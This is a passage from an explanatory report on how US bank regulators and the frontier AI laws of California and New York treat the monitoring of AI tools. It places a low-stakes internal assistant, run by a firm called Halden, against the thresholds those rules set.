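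That would be sensible advice for an internal assistant too, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote says a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it states that regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced that the regulators would soon ask for comments on banks' use of generative AI.

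Some regulators do, however, look at banks' internal tools. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June 2026, examiners had begun asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

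On November 4, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its own examiners that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, it refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that includes ordinary AI tools. Performance monitoring is one of the framework's sixteen components. Examiners are supposed to look harder at uses where a failure would have worse consequences, however simple the technology. In the framework's example, a simple program allowed to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. An assistant for expense rules would presumably rank low as well. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. A bank may still start keeping records so that it can answer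 an examiner's questions.

For federal agencies, Rao and colleagues point to the continuous monitoring requirements in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum sets minimum practices, including ongoing monitoring, for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as people's rights or safety. A tool that helps decide who gets a benefit could qualify, while one that tells staff how to file their expenses normally wouldn't.

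The frontier AI laws of California and New York address much more severe harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements. Neither law applies to Halden, because it only rents a model. SB 53 also requires developers to give California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But the law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A coding assistant that slowly got worse at its job inside one of these companies would fall far below that threshold.
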